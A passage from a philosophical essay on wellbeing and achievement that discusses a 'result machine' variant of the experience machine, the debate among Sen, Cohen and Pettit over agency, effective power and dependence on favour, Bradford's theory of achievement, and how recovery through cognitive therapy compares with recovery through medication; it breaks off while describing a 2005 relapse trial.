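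Opinions may also be changing. Lindsey (2023), in *Choosing the experience machine*, quotes Megan Fritts, a philosophy professor in Arkansas, who wrote in 2021 that all but one of her students wanted to enter the machine for life. She had taught the example many times and had never seen this before. This is only one class, and it is no better evidence than Annas's classes.

None of these surveys offered anyone the result machine. In the Boris story, a person in the machine has lost touch with reality and does not really do the things he seems to do, so the answers cannot show which of these losses people mind. A better survey would leave Boris in the real world with real results and vary only whether he brought them about.

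### Which of the hedonist's replies reach the result machine

Hedonists have offered several explanations of why people reject the tank, and some of them also apply to the result machine. Distrust of the technology hardly applies to it. A person in the tank would be helpless if the machine failed or its operators turned cruel, which is a good reason to stay out even if only pleasure matters. The woman with the result machine is in her orchard, so she can see whether the trees are recovering and work on them herself if they are not.

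Moral objections also have less force against the result machine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that people rank a real life above an identical simulated one because the real life contributes something to the world. The result machine contributes as much as its user would have, so anyone who still thinks the user is missing something must have another reason.

The objection from status quo bias does apply to the result machine. People who have always done their own work may dislike handing it over simply because that would be a change. A woman who had owned a result machine since childhood might be just as unwilling to give it up for ten years of pruning. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still treats this bias, along with risk aversion, as a challenge to the usual interpretation of the experience machine. Bramble answers that a bias may explain what people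 would choose without affecting their judgment that the machine is not best for them. He accepts that the same bias could distort that judgment, and that hedonists who say so deserve a serious reply.

Another argument against the judgment appeals to evolution. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who cared about accomplishment for its own sake became better hunters, and that their groups rewarded them with food and status. We might then have inherited a belief in the value of achievement that was useful to our ancestors but is not true. This applies even more directly to the result machine than to the tank, since the result machine removes achievement itself. Bramble asks how wanting to achieve things would lead people to believe that achievement is good for everyone. He also asks which beliefs about welfare would survive the same argument. It could count against hedonism too, unless hedonists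 can show that the belief in the value of pleasure has a better origin.

Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, argues that most people would refuse any new life, however happy and productive, if it meant never seeing their family and friends again, so their refusal reveals little about machines. This point does not apply to someone who uses the result machine at home. Kawall also argues that people value many things besides their own welfare. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades sacrifices his welfare for something he cares about more. Similarly, the woman may care about doing her own pruning without being any better off for doing it. This point applies fully to the result machine, and no survey of which machines people would accept could answer it.

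On Feldman's version of hedonism, pleasure counts for more when a person takes it in something true. This explains why the tank would be a bad choice, since most of the pleasures in it rest on false beliefs. But the woman takes pleasure in her orchard's recovery, which is real. Feldman's adjustment therefore accounts for the loss of contact with reality but not for the loss of activity.

Finally, hedonists can appeal to the pleasure of acting. This argument is difficult to use against the experience machine, because the machine could also supply the feeling of acting. Bramble considers the reply that the pleasures of free action require real freedom, but he notes that they would have to be valuable enough to outweigh all the other pleasures in the machine. Agheli, in *An Intentionalist Refutation of the Experience Machine Debate*, instead uses Mill's ranking of pleasures to argue that those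 requiring intellect and effort are superior to the automatic ones in the machine.

The appeal is much stronger against the result machine. The woman knows that she did not restore the orchard, so she misses the satisfaction of having done it, and she may be bored. A hedonist can agree that she is worse off and explain the whole difference by lost pleasure. To rule that out, we would have to give her the satisfaction too, by making her believe she had done the work. But then she would be deceived about her own life, and we could not tell whether the deception or the missing work made it worse.

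Another variation involves no deception. Suppose two women each spend ten years restoring an orchard, and both know there is an even chance that a machine has already guaranteed the result. One orchard recovers because of the pruning, and the other would have recovered anyway. The women have the same experiences and neither believes anything false, but only one has saved her orchard. A hedonist has to say that their lives went equally well. Someone who thinks the first woman's life went better gives weight to achievement itself. The difference seems fairly small, perhaps because both women did all the work.

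## People who are cared for by others

Everyone relies at some time on other people to produce results for them. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen used the example of infants, who cannot feed themselves, to argue that people can benefit greatly from something without doing anything. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because she would not have wanted it, although they think it would improve her chances of recovery. Sen also described a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she wants, in one version because volunteers always help her and in another because she has servants who must obey her. All of these people receive care, but they differ greatly in how much their own wishes determine what happens to them.

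### Sen's distinctions

In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen views people in terms of both wellbeing and agency, and holds that neither can be reduced to the other. For Sen, agency concerns what a person can do in line with her own conception of the good, which may have little to do with her own welfare. Alkire's *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (2008) gives the example of someone who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter, which advances her aims but leaves her tired and anxious.

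Sen also separates achievement from freedom. A rich man who fasts and a poor man who starves are equally badly nourished, but the rich man could eat. Sen calls the things a person manages to be or do, such as being healthy or seeing friends, her *functionings*, and her freedom to have them her *capability*. His "achievement" is wider than achieved welfare because it includes functionings that somebody else brought about. Economists often consider only what people end up with. Sen (1987) observed in *Freedom of Choice* that standard consumer theory implies a shopper would be just as well off if she lost every option except the one she was going to choose. He questioned this because it gives no weight to having a choice.

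In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen distinguished between a person's aims being achieved and the person helping to achieve them. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, illustrates this distinction with someone who wants violence to end in two countries but takes part in the peace process in only one. If both conflicts end, she has *realized agency success* in both countries because what she wanted has happened, but she has *instrumental agency success* only in the country where she took part.

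For people in care, the most useful of Sen's distinctions is between control and effective power. A person has *control* when she makes the choice and directs the procedure herself. She has *effective power* when something happens because she would choose it, no matter who carries it out. Keleher compares this to carrying out a will. When a family pays for a cousin's education because a dead man asked them to, his wishes still have an effect, though he no longer controls anything.

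The word "because" separates effective power from realized success. Suppose Alex wants a chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes one by mistake after picking up the wrong cake mix. Alex has realized success but no effective power. Keleher thinks Sen should not count this accident as an achievement of Alex's agency. This seems right, since nothing about Alex explains why the cake exists.

### Cohen's objection

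In *Equality of What?* (1993), Cohen discussed what egalitarians should try to make equal. He agreed with much of Sen's approach, including his reasons for rejecting two common answers. If we look only at people's goods, we miss that a disabled person may get much less out of the same goods than someone else. If we look only at satisfaction, or utility, we miss the other things goods do for people. Both men were interested in something between goods and utility, which Cohen named *midfare*. Midfare is the states that goods produce in a person, which in turn affect how satisfied she is. A meal is a good, being nourished is midfare, and enjoying the meal is utility.

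Sen called this middle ground "capability". Cohen thought the name was misleading. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) and *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon, 2015) both set out his argument.

1. Goods give people capabilities, which they can use to do things for themselves.
2. Goods also benefit people who exercise no capability. Food nourishes a baby who does nothing to get it, and her enjoyment is not the only reason to feed her. Adults benefit passively from a nutrient drip, from sunlight and from living where there is no malaria.
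3. So midfare includes more than capabilities and their exercise.
4. Sen sometimes uses "capability" for the whole of midfare and sometimes for the freedom to do things. His argument for midfare therefore seems to support a life of choice and activity, although it does not.
5. A theory that looks only at capability leaves out passive benefits and overrates the place of freedom and activity in wellbeing.

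Cohen called Sen's picture of the person "athletic", arguing that people get many benefits that they do not "literally succeed in getting". He accepted that freedom is valuable and counted it as part of midfare.

The baby, like the child vaccinated in infancy, is a strong counterexample to the view that all welfare is achieved. The example also counts against a theory that explains every benefit by what a person wants, because milk would benefit a baby too weak to want it. But it does not refute a mixed view, on which some goods benefit a person however she gets them and others only if she achieves them.

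### Sen's denial

Sen replied that he had never intended athleticism, and that words such as "capability" and "achieving" had misled Cohen. He argued that other people's choices and public policy can greatly help a person to live as she would like. In an earlier paper, he had given the example of a woman who does not want to be mugged. She is freer because the police prevent street crime, even though she does not direct their patrols.

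In 1994, Cohen objected that Sen often called it freedom when a person's preference merely happened to come true. If the police would have patrolled the same streets whatever a woman wanted, it is hard to see her safety as a result of her power. Pettit, a philosopher who defends Sen, answers that her safety is not a coincidence, since the police prevent crime because citizens generally want them to, and citizens would force them to change if they stopped.

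This answer works only if the woman wants what other citizens want. If she alone came to prefer streets without police, the patrols would continue. Pettit accepts that this kind of power is modest and collective. Sen had also said in the Dewey Lectures that effective power must sometimes be understood in terms of what nearly all members of a group would choose. A group can therefore have effective power over something while any one member has almost none.

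The police example shows that Sen does not think people must do everything for themselves. But it does not explain the benefit to the infant, who is as safe as her mother even though she has no opinion about policing and nobody consults her. Cohen is still right that a person can benefit without acting or exercising power.

### The preference-tracking test

Pettit gives a more exact account of effective power, which he calls *decisive preference*. A person has decisive choice when her choice settles what happens, and decisive preference when what happens depends on how she is disposed to choose, whether or not she gets to choose. The disposition must be one she actually has, so doctors who did what a perfectly sensible patient would want would not be giving their actual patient any power.

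A patient can get what she prefers without getting it through her own agency. Suppose a nurse brings soup on cold days and salad on hot days, and the patient happens to want exactly that. She gets what she wants all year, but if she had wanted salad on a cold day, she would still have got soup.

The preference-tracking test is therefore whether the result would have been different if the person had wanted something different. Pettit's full account can be put more formally. Let X be the set of options at issue, and let H be the range of attitudes that her helper might have towards her, from devotion to dislike. Her preference is decisive over X if, for every option x in X and every attitude h in H:

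*If she preferred x, and the helper's attitude were h, she would get x, and she would get it because she preferred it.*

The condition has to hold for every option because otherwise people could free themselves just by changing what they want. A prisoner would become free by learning to prefer his cell. In Keleher's example, a woman intends to vote for a certain candidate, but on election day the candidate's armed supporters force her to do so. She casts the vote she wanted to cast all along, but she would have cast the same one if she had preferred the opponent.

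Pettit similarly argues that the condition should not depend on the helper's favour. If it did, a servant whose master interferes with him could become free by learning to flatter the master or hide from him. Pettit thinks this conflicts with our ordinary idea of freedom, just as calling a contented prisoner free does.

A helper can act on someone's preferences by listening to what she says now, following instructions she left in the past, or guessing what she wants, knowing that she will dismiss him if he guesses badly. She might also go along with an arrangement only because it gives her what she wants, and step in if it stops. Pettit calls this *virtual* control, since her preference governs what happens without her having to do anything.

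### Dependence on favour

Pettit's main example of dependence on favour is an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He pays for food, excellent teachers, cheap helicopter travel and treatment in foreign hospitals, and does not mind if people decline them. His subjects can have whichever options they prefer, but only while he remains generous. In a second version, they secure his generosity by flattering him and his family. Cohen had written that anything a person actually has counts as something she has access to, however she came to have it. Pettit doubts many people would accept this after considering the ruler's subjects.

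The second version is easy to condemn, and even a hedonist could object to it, because a life of flattery is probably unpleasant. The first version is harder to assess. The subjects may worry that the ruler will change his mind, but Pettit means his argument to hold however likely the generosity is to continue. If the subjects neither flatter nor worry, the remaining objection is that nobody should have that sort of power over other people. That is a serious objection to the regime, but it is less clear that the ruler's power makes an untroubled subject's life go worse.

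Begon argues that public policy should aim to give people secure control over the central parts of their lives, but she says that this control need not be part of wellbeing. On her view, a government that sterilises people by force insults them by distrusting their judgment, whatever the effect on their welfare. She even says that a government should not rid an area of malaria without involving the people who live there, although a democratic decision would be enough. Cohen could accept her account of what governments owe people and still insist that living without malaria is good for those who had no say in its removal.

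Begon uses "control" more broadly than Sen. She agrees with Pettit that an unconscious patient is free if she gets the treatment she prefers because she prefers it. Sen would call this effective power. Begon also describes effective freedom, Sen's later name for effective power, as the world conforming to someone's will by coincidence. The passages Keleher quotes show that this is a misreading, because Sen requires others to act as the person would choose "for that exact reason". Begon and Sen therefore disagree mainly about whether the person's power must also be secure against a change of heart.

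### The patient, the infant and the disabled woman

The table shows the result of the test for each of them. It also includes two more versions of the disabled woman's case, one in which she has no help and one in which a public service sends helpers.

| Person | Would she get whichever option she preferred? | Because she preferred it? | Whatever the helper's attitude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious patient | Yes, for this treatment | Yes | Only if the doctors have to comply |
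| Infant | No | Sometimes, as when she cries for milk | No |
| Disabled woman without help | No, she can only stay in | No | She has no helper |
| Disabled woman with volunteers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disabled woman with a public service | Yes | Yes | Only if she has a right to the help |
| Disabled woman with servants who must obey | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The patient has no control, but she can have complete effective power over this one decision. Her power and welfare can also conflict, since following her wishes may prevent her recovery if the doctors are right about the treatment. Whether her power depends on favour is determined by how the hospital works. A doctor who follows her wishes only out of kindness could change his mind at the bedside, but not easily if the law required him to comply.

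The infant's parents respond to some of her preferences, but they would not let her swallow a button however much she wanted to, and they would be bad parents if they did. As Alkire points out, Sen's account presumes rational agents, and it is unclear how to assess the agency of very young children. So the infant's failing the test only places her nourishment near the delivered end of the scale and is no criticism of her parents.

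Without help, the disabled woman fails the test even on a day when she wants to stay at home, because she could not go out if she wanted to. With volunteers, she can go out whenever she wants, but they could stop coming. In a 2001 reply that Begon quotes, Sen wrote that she had the capability to move around freely whether volunteers or servants helped her. Pettit had acknowledged that Sen never explicitly required independence from favour, but he believed that Sen's reasoning supported this requirement. Sen's reply shows that he did not accept it as a condition of having a capability.

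Sen's position has some merit. The woman gets to the market either way, and a devoted volunteer may be more reliable than a bored employee. Servants who must obey her still expect their wages, so she would lose their help if she ran out of money, though not if they came to dislike her. Pettit allows that people can be more or less independent of others' favour. A legal right to public helpers might make her more secure than private wealth would. A service that could cut her hours of help at will would leave her less secure, like someone who relies on a companion product that its maker can withdraw.

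Independence from favour can also have drawbacks. The woman's security comes from the servants' duty to obey, which raises ethical concerns about the servants. Begon suggests that machines could replace them in the example. If one of the volunteers visits because he likes the woman, his visits are valuable to her partly because he could have stayed away. Independence from other people's goodwill is therefore reasonable to want for transport and meals, but much less so for friendship.

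### Dependence and agency

Scholars of disability object to the assumption that someone who needs help must be less of an agent. Many disabled activists use "independence" to mean deciding how to live, not doing everything unaided. Philosophers who write about *relational autonomy* hold that people need relationships both to develop the ability to direct their own lives and to exercise it. On their view, every agent depends on others, so dependence and agency are compatible.

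Keleher's discussion of the postal system supports them, although she uses it to make a different point. Someone who posts a letter relies on others to collect, route and deliver it, and would gain nothing by having to choose the van and the airport. Nobody thinks of the sender as less of an agent for this. The disabled woman relies on a helper to get to the market in much the same way. People notice her dependence more, perhaps because most of them use the post and few need a helper.

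The terms on which the woman gets help may diminish her agency. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* argues that the capability approach comes closer to Pettit's view if it explicitly lists capabilities for self-respect and dignity, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum does. The paper uses disability as an example. The woman might go out every day and still lack one of these capabilities, because she has to seem cheerful and grateful to keep her helpers.

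Researchers who measure agency could easily overlook such differences. In 2008, Alkire reviewed the measures used in poverty research and found that they tended to cover direct control and neglect effective power. The most common measures recorded things that people supposedly need to be agents, such as literacy, land or tools. Alkire imagines two people with the same land and tools. One loves farming, while the other would rather play the guitar in the city but stays because of his ageing parents. Measured by their land and tools, they have equal agency. Similarly, a researcher who recorded only who performs each task would not distinguish a disabled woman whose helpers follow her wishes from one whose helpers follow a timetable.

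Relational autonomy also raises a difficulty for the preference-tracking test, which takes a person's preferences as given, because helpers often help form those preferences. Suppose a man with a severe intellectual disability discovers that he wants to live by the sea only after his sister has taken him there several times and talked with him about it. She has helped him become more of an agent. But she could also have steered him towards the home most convenient for her, and he would still have ended up with what he preferred.

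Begon also requires that a person's choice be free of coercion, rest on the relevant facts and follow careful thought, which would rule out some steering. If we apply this standard strictly, the man may never meet it, even with the best possible help. Relational theorists would be reluctant to conclude that he has no agency worth respecting.

### A perfectly obedient helper

Suppose the disabled woman has a helper whose contract obliges him to do whatever she would prefer, and who knows her well enough to do it without instructions. She would like a book of her late mother's recipes, so he collects them, tries them out and has them printed. If she had preferred an album of family photographs, he would have made that instead. She passes the preference-tracking test completely, but like the owner of a result machine, she has the result without having done anything to produce it.

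The test therefore measures a person's power over outcomes, not her achievement. A person can also achieve a good deal with very little power. A prisoner who uses scraps of paper to teach himself to draw has achieved something, though hardly anything else in his day depends on his preferences.

Cohen recognised that a person can value having things as she wants them and, separately, making them so herself. He added that doing it oneself sometimes matters little. That seems true of street lighting, and of most of what the helper does for the woman on an ordinary day. It is less obviously true of the recipe book, which she might have enjoyed putting together and would have been proud to give to her children.

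Even a perfect helper cannot give her every option she might prefer. If she wants to try out the recipes herself, he can fetch the flour and read the instructions aloud, but he cannot try them out for her.

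## A success reached with other people's help

If the helper measured, chopped and stirred as well as fetching the flour, it would be less clear that the woman had tried out the recipes herself. Most success involves some help of this kind, and the question is how much help a person can have and still count as having achieved the success herself.

Suppose Nina reaches the same summit three times. The first time, she plans the route and climbs alone. The second time, a guide chooses the route and decides when to rest, but she climbs every metre herself. The third time, porters carry her up in a chair. She enjoys the same view each time. At what point does reaching the summit stop being her achievement?

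### Difficulty and competence

Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) offers a general theory that can answer this. Bradford (2016) summarizes the theory in *Featured Philosop-her*, defining an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product need not be valuable. Standing on top of Everest is worth nothing in itself, yet the first ascent was a great achievement. Not every process with a product is an achievement, since an acorn achieves nothing by growing into an oak.

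Difficulty depends on the person. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for Bradford, but it is for Jim, who has only one arm. Difficulty also changes with practice, so learning to drive is an achievement but everyday driving is not. According to Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, Bradford thinks difficulty depends on how much intense effort a person expends.

The competence condition excludes people who work hard with a thoroughly confused idea of what they are doing. Bradford considers requiring instead that the process would reliably produce the product. She rejects this because many real achievements, such as winning a race against many very skilled runners, were unlikely. In the book, she explains competence roughly as having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the product. Epoche Magazine's *How to Drive a Car* discusses one of her examples, a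 driver called Rudy, whose competence depends partly on what he knows about how his vehicle works.

Nina meets both conditions when she climbs alone, provided the climb is hard for her. She reads the snow, chooses the route and judges whether to turn back, and her understanding of these things helps explain why she gets to the top.

The guide relieves Nina of some of the effort and much of the thinking. She may not know why they crossed the glacier before dawn, but she knows how to use an ice axe and where to put her feet, and she does the climbing herself. Climbing the mountain is still her achievement, though a smaller one than it would be without a guide, and finding the route is the guide's.

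Nina may suffer badly from cold and fear in the chair, but enduring a journey is different from bringing it about. Bradford says that getting to the top of Everest by helicopter is hardly an achievement, and the same is true of reaching the summit in the chair. But if Nina could not walk and had spent two years raising money, recruiting porters and designing the chair, she would have achieved something difficult by getting an expedition to the summit, although she would not have climbed the mountain.

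Difficulty and competence both come in degrees, so there is no exact point at which reaching the summit stops being Nina's achievement. The guide might carry her pack, then cut steps for her, then haul her up the steep sections on a short rope. Each kind of help reduces her effort or makes her understanding matter less. Once the part left to her is easy, the guide is mostly taking her to the summit.

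### The credit test

Bradford says that a process must involve enough competence for the achievement to be "genuinely creditable" to the person. This suggests the credit test, under which a person gets credit for a result if her competent effort explains it, despite the help she had. This test and the preference-tracking test can give different results. If the porters would turn back whenever Nina asked, she would have much effective power over the trip but no credit for the ascent.

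*Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) similarly contrasts getting one's dream job through hard work and talent with getting it through nepotism. Real cases often involve both. An uncle might arrange an interview for his niece, who then gets the job because she outperforms every other candidate.

Some philosophers require less. In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore (2007) holds that a person achieves a goal if it comes about at least partly through her own efforts. Someone who starts a company to get rich, goes bankrupt and then inherits millions has received a windfall, because his efforts did nothing to produce the money. Raibley likewise requires only some causal contribution. If the porters put Nina down ten metres below the summit and she strolled to the top, she would have contributed something to getting there. But she would fail the credit test, because the stroll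 explains very little of how she reached the summit.

Bradford and Portmore also seem to disagree about luck. Bradford lists the development of penicillin among achievements that involved considerable luck. Portmore calls Alexander Fleming's discovery a windfall, because it resulted from his failure to keep mould out of his bacterial cultures. They may be thinking of different products, since contaminating a dish takes no skill, while recognising what the mould has done and turning it into a medicine takes a good deal.

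### Why achievement might be good for the achiever

We might admire Nina more for climbing alone without thinking that it was better for her. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) retells Bradford's example of two novelists who write equally good books. Smith struggles with procrastination and writer's block. Jones has the same problems, but he also loses his wife, his pet and his home, and is clinically depressed the whole time. Jones's achievement seems greater, so an achievement's value does not seem to come only from its product. But we wouldn't conclude that Jones was better off than Smith during those years.

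Bradford links achievement to a person's good through perfectionism. She argues that the will is a characteristic human capacity, that doing something difficult exercises it extensively, and that competence exercises rationality. On this view, Jones's struggle was good for him in one respect, though he lost far more than he gained. *Not Always Worth the Effort* objects that Bradford focuses too narrowly on the will, and proposes that an achievement can exercise any of a range of capacities. If so, the guided climb might be worth as much to Nina as the solo one, as long as she climbed more skilfully without having to find the way.

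Keller (2004) argues that achieving any goal makes a person better off in one respect, even if the goal's object would not otherwise have been good for her. The more productive effort she put into achieving it, the more she benefits. He accepts that someone whose goal is to eat a bowlful of gravel would be better off failing, so the benefit can be much smaller than the harm.

Portmore accepts that people gain more from success when they have invested more in it, but denies that effort is the right measure of investment. Suppose the complete works of Hemingway and Tolstoy were equally long and equally rewarding, but Hemingway's came in more volumes and required more trips to the library. Keller's principle implies that reading all of Hemingway would do a person more good than reading all of Tolstoy. Portmore finds this highly counterintuitive, which seems right.

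He proposes measuring investment by sacrifice instead. Fred and Greg train equally hard for the Olympics. Fred is a loner who would rather train than do anything else, while Greg dislikes training and hates being away from his wife and children. Greg has more to gain from a medal, because without one he will have given up his time with them for nothing.

Portmore calls this idea the *Not-for-Naught View*. A person makes a sacrifice when she knowingly chooses what is worse for her to make some end more likely. The outcome redeems her sacrifice to the extent that she would have thought it worth making if she had known the outcome from the start. Redemption can at most make up for what she gave up, so nobody has a reason to make sacrifices just to redeem them.

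This view explains why success can matter so much to someone's welfare, but redemption and achievement can each occur without the other. One of Portmore's characters, Dave, works a second job for years to pay for his daughter's education. She dies just before college, and he spends the savings on a comfortable retirement with his wife. If he would have made the sacrifice for that too, it was not in vain, although he never achieved his goal. Another, Dr Smith, neglects her family for decades to cure people of Alzheimer's disease. She discovers a cure, but collapses on her way to publish it, and a stranger destroys her records before she dies. Her discovery is a great intellectual achievement, but her sacrifices are still unredeemed. (As Hooker explains, a hedonist would deny that the failure in itself made her life go worse.) Nina's case could resemble Dave's. If she sold her car to pay the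 porters and thought the view was worth it, the trip in the chair would redeem her sacrifice without being an achievement.

The idea of redemption appears earlier in Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1993), which argues that the value of a life need not equal the sum of the person's wellbeing at each moment. Velleman compares two lives that each include ten troubled years of marriage. In one, the marriage ends in divorce and a happy second marriage follows at once. In the other, the first marriage matures and becomes happy. The person is equally well off at each moment in both lives, but Velleman thinks the second life may be better because the bad years became the foundation of the good ones.

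Velleman prefers the second life, in which the person's efforts succeeded, even if the person had an equally strong desire to start afresh with someone else and never acted on it. He adds this desire to answer the objection that the second life is better only because it satisfies an old desire to make the first marriage work. With the addition, each life satisfies one desire and frustrates the other. He makes the same point about a politician whose years of toil end either in an election victory or in a lottery win. Like the unearned wealth in Annas's classroom, the lottery money might make the politician just as comfortable, but it would make his struggles superfluous.

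Velleman says he is not committed to these particular judgments, and offers them as reasonable examples of how adding up moments could go wrong. Another work called *Well-Being and Time* holds that the story of a life should count only when it affects the person's experience. It is hard to imagine the two marriages without such an effect, since a person who regards ten years as a total loss will probably feel that loss at times.

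The marriages also illustrate a person's own agency less clearly than the election does. Repairing a marriage takes two people, so each spouse succeeds with the other's help. A marriage might also improve merely because a difficult relative moved abroad. Then the happiness would follow the trouble without resulting from it, and Velleman would have less reason to prefer that life.

Raibley's theory connects achievement and welfare most directly, because it makes realising one's values central to faring well. *Happiness is not Well-Being* (Raibley 2011) adds that happiness benefits a person directly only if she values it, if it is a form of valuing, or if it supports her disposition to realise her values. This seems too strict for Nina's third trip, since her delight in the view surely does her some good even if she cares little about mountains. Raibley later raised a similar difficulty with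 the example of someone who buys a nice apple on impulse at a market and eats it. He concluded that satisfying a mere desire should also contribute something to welfare.

### Needless difficulty

If difficulty adds value, people seem to have a reason to hop through marathons and wash their clothes on a washboard. Bradford replies that difficulty is only one source of value, and that there are usually more valuable achievements to pursue. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a scientist who ignores all previous research and all offers of funding, and so finds a cure for cancer several years late. Bradford would say that his achievement is greater because it was harder, but that the suffering he could have prevented matters far more.

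That reply works better for the scientist's case than for the laundry, because a person with a free afternoon might have nothing more important to do. Bradford is willing to accept this. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and what they do in their free time suggests what they think is worth doing for its own sake. She also cites Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper*, which imagines a world where anyone can have anything at the touch of a button. Suits thought people there would play games, which put unnecessary obstacles in the way of a goal.

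But bakers and chess players choose obstacles that call for skill. Portmore distinguishes this kind of difficulty from mere effort. Counting two jars of marbles with a push-button counter takes twice as much effort as counting one, but is no more difficult, because it requires no more skill, strength, stamina or ingenuity. If we accept his distinction, Nina could make her climb a greater achievement by taking a harder face of the mountain, but not by walking back for a hat she did not need.

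Some great achievements seem to take little effort. By some accounts Mozart composed effortlessly, and Portmore notes that this would not make his symphonies lesser achievements. A writer at Philosophical Disquisitions recalls plodding through mathematics problems that a friend solved quickly and elegantly, and thinking that the friend had achieved more. Finding an elegant method may be harder than using a clumsy one, but that would not explain Mozart's case. In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019), Ian Dunkle argues that an account based on competition handles needless difficulty, luck and effortless art better than Bradford's does.

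If achievement were measured by effort, a guide who taught Nina a technique that halved the strain on her arms would have made her climb less of an achievement. It is more natural to say that the guide helped her climb better.

Pointless feats raise a different problem. Walking on one's hands from Oxford to London is extremely difficult, and Portmore calls it an achievement of sorts, even if nobody notices. Keller would say that it benefits anyone who has made it a goal. Scanlon avoids this result by counting only rational goals, but he then has to explain which goals are rational, and many people would struggle to say why climbing a mountain is more rational than walking on one's hands. On Bradford's theory, even the success of a person who sets out to cause cancer seems to have some value, though the harm would outweigh it.

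It is also unclear how much any of these achievements should count. In *First steps in an axiology of goals*, Dorsey treats how to compare the worth of people's projects as a problem for any theory that makes achieving goals the main element of welfare. Nina, for example, would want to know whether reaching a summit is worth losing a toe to frostbite.

### Teachers, partners and luck

Other people invented crampons and taught Nina to use them. If every kind of help reduced an achievement, hardly anyone would have achieved much.

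The credit test avoids this result because a teacher's help can work through the pupil's competence. Nina climbs well because an instructor taught her, and she reaches the top because she climbs well. The porters get her there without relying on anything she knows or does. A guide can help in either way. He shares some of his understanding if he tells her that they are crossing the glacier before dawn because the snow bridges are still frozen, but if he just tells her to keep up, she depends on his understanding instead of her own.

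Partners are different again. Bradford's example of a great achievement is the first ascent of Everest, which Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay made together. Both made an enormous and highly skilled effort, and neither man's effort was less intense because the other was there. Credit for one need not reduce credit for the other.

Luck can also be necessary for an achievement without explaining it on its own. Nina might have failed if a storm had arrived a day earlier, but good weather would not have taken an incompetent climber to the top. She was also lucky to have strong lungs and parents who could pay for lessons. That is a good reason not to look down on people who never had the chance to climb, and perhaps to doubt that she deserves much praise, but she still climbed the mountain.

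### Getting up and calming down

Bradford's point about Jim's shoelaces applies to moods. A severely depressed man may need more intense effort to get out of bed than Nina needs on her mountain, even though his neighbour gets up every day without noticing. The depressed man may also do it competently. He has learned that he will stay in bed if he picks up his phone, so he leaves it in the kitchen at night, puts his feet on the floor before he can argue with himself, and is up by nine.

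Depression turns ordinary mornings into achievements for him, but that does not make it good for him. He is much better off on a day when he gets up easily and achieves nothing by it. Portmore's view is consistent with this, since it covers only hardships that people choose for the sake of some end. In his example, a lonely man is bitten by a dog and meets his future partner in the emergency room. The man is lucky to have met her, but he did not choose to be bitten, so he made no sacrifice that needed redeeming.

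Whether calming oneself is an achievement depends first on what caused the calm. If Ruth's anxiety would have passed by ten anyway, she did not calm herself. If the breathing worked, her year of practice is good evidence of competence. It is less clear that the task was difficult enough to be an achievement, since using a familiar technique on an ordinary evening is much like driving around on an ordinary day. Calming herself the night before an interview, when she cannot read a page, may be hard enough. Effort is an awkward measure of difficulty here, because trying hard to calm down can get in the way, as it can with falling asleep, and much of Ruth's skill may lie in not straining.

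Suppose a friend sends Ruth a message at half past nine, reminding her to do the breathing exercise. Ruth still has to do the exercise herself. If the breathing is the hard part, the message takes away very little of her achievement, much as a guide takes away little by telling Nina when to set off. But a frightened person may be unable to think of the exercise on her own and find it quite easy once she starts, in which case the friend has done most of what was difficult. If Ruth had asked her friend the day before to send the message, because she knew she would forget, it would be part of her own competent plan, like setting an alarm.

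A friend who stays on the phone and counts each breath does more of the calming, and one who tells funny stories until Ruth forgets the interview has calmed her himself. Bradford's theory gives no exact point at which the calm stops being Ruth's own achievement, and it gives none for the summit either.

The depressed man's sister might phone every morning at nine and keep talking until he is standing up. If starting is the hardest part for him, he achieves less on those mornings than when he gets up alone. But she would be wrong to stop phoning so that he could achieve more, especially if he then stayed in bed.

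## Relief from medication and relief from learned skills

Suppose Martin and Joan are equally depressed. Martin takes an antidepressant, and Joan has cognitive therapy, a form of psychotherapy that teaches patients to examine their own thoughts. Four months later, both are sleeping normally, enjoying their friends' company and back at work. If they feel equally well and are equally active, does their welfare differ?

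Like Ruth's evenings, both recoveries are partly delivered and partly achieved. But Martin's tablets work without him having to think anything through, whereas Joan's therapy would have done little if she had only sat and listened.

### What Joan learns to do

Joan first learns to notice what she thinks when her mood drops. A friend cancels lunch, for example, and within a minute Joan feels wretched. She used to believe the cancellation itself caused this. With practice, she notices that she first had the thought that her friend and everyone else are tired of her. She writes the thought down, along with how strongly she believes it.

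Joan then treats the thought as a claim that could be false. Her friend did cancel, and sounded short on the phone. But the friend had suggested lunch, and her son has been ill all week. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, Joan can run a small test by writing down what she expects her friend to say and then offering another date.

Finally, she acts on the result. If her friend gladly accepts, Joan has a reason to give up the thought, and the two have lunch together. If her friend puts her off for the third time, the thought may have been partly right, and Joan can ask what is wrong or spend more time with other people. The method differs from positive thinking because the evidence sometimes supports the unpleasant thought.

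Steven Hollon, a psychologist who has run several trials of the therapy, said in Vanderbilt University's *Research challenges current guidelines on treating moderate to severe depression* (2005) that patients "walk out of the door with those skills". They get homework starting with the first session, and in later sessions they prepare for problems likely to come up after treatment ends. Hollon's impression is that patients have to apply the skills deliberately at first, but that this later becomes second nature.

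### What happened when treatment stopped

If Joan has learned a skill, she should still have it when the sessions end. Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues (2005), in *Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications*, tested this with people who had already responded to treatment. The patients came from an earlier stage of the same research, which *Cognitive therapy vs medications in the treatment of moderate to severe depression* (2005) describes. In that stage, 120 people with moderate to severe depression took medication for 16 weeks and 60 had cognitive therapy. (Another 60 took a placebo for eight weeks.)

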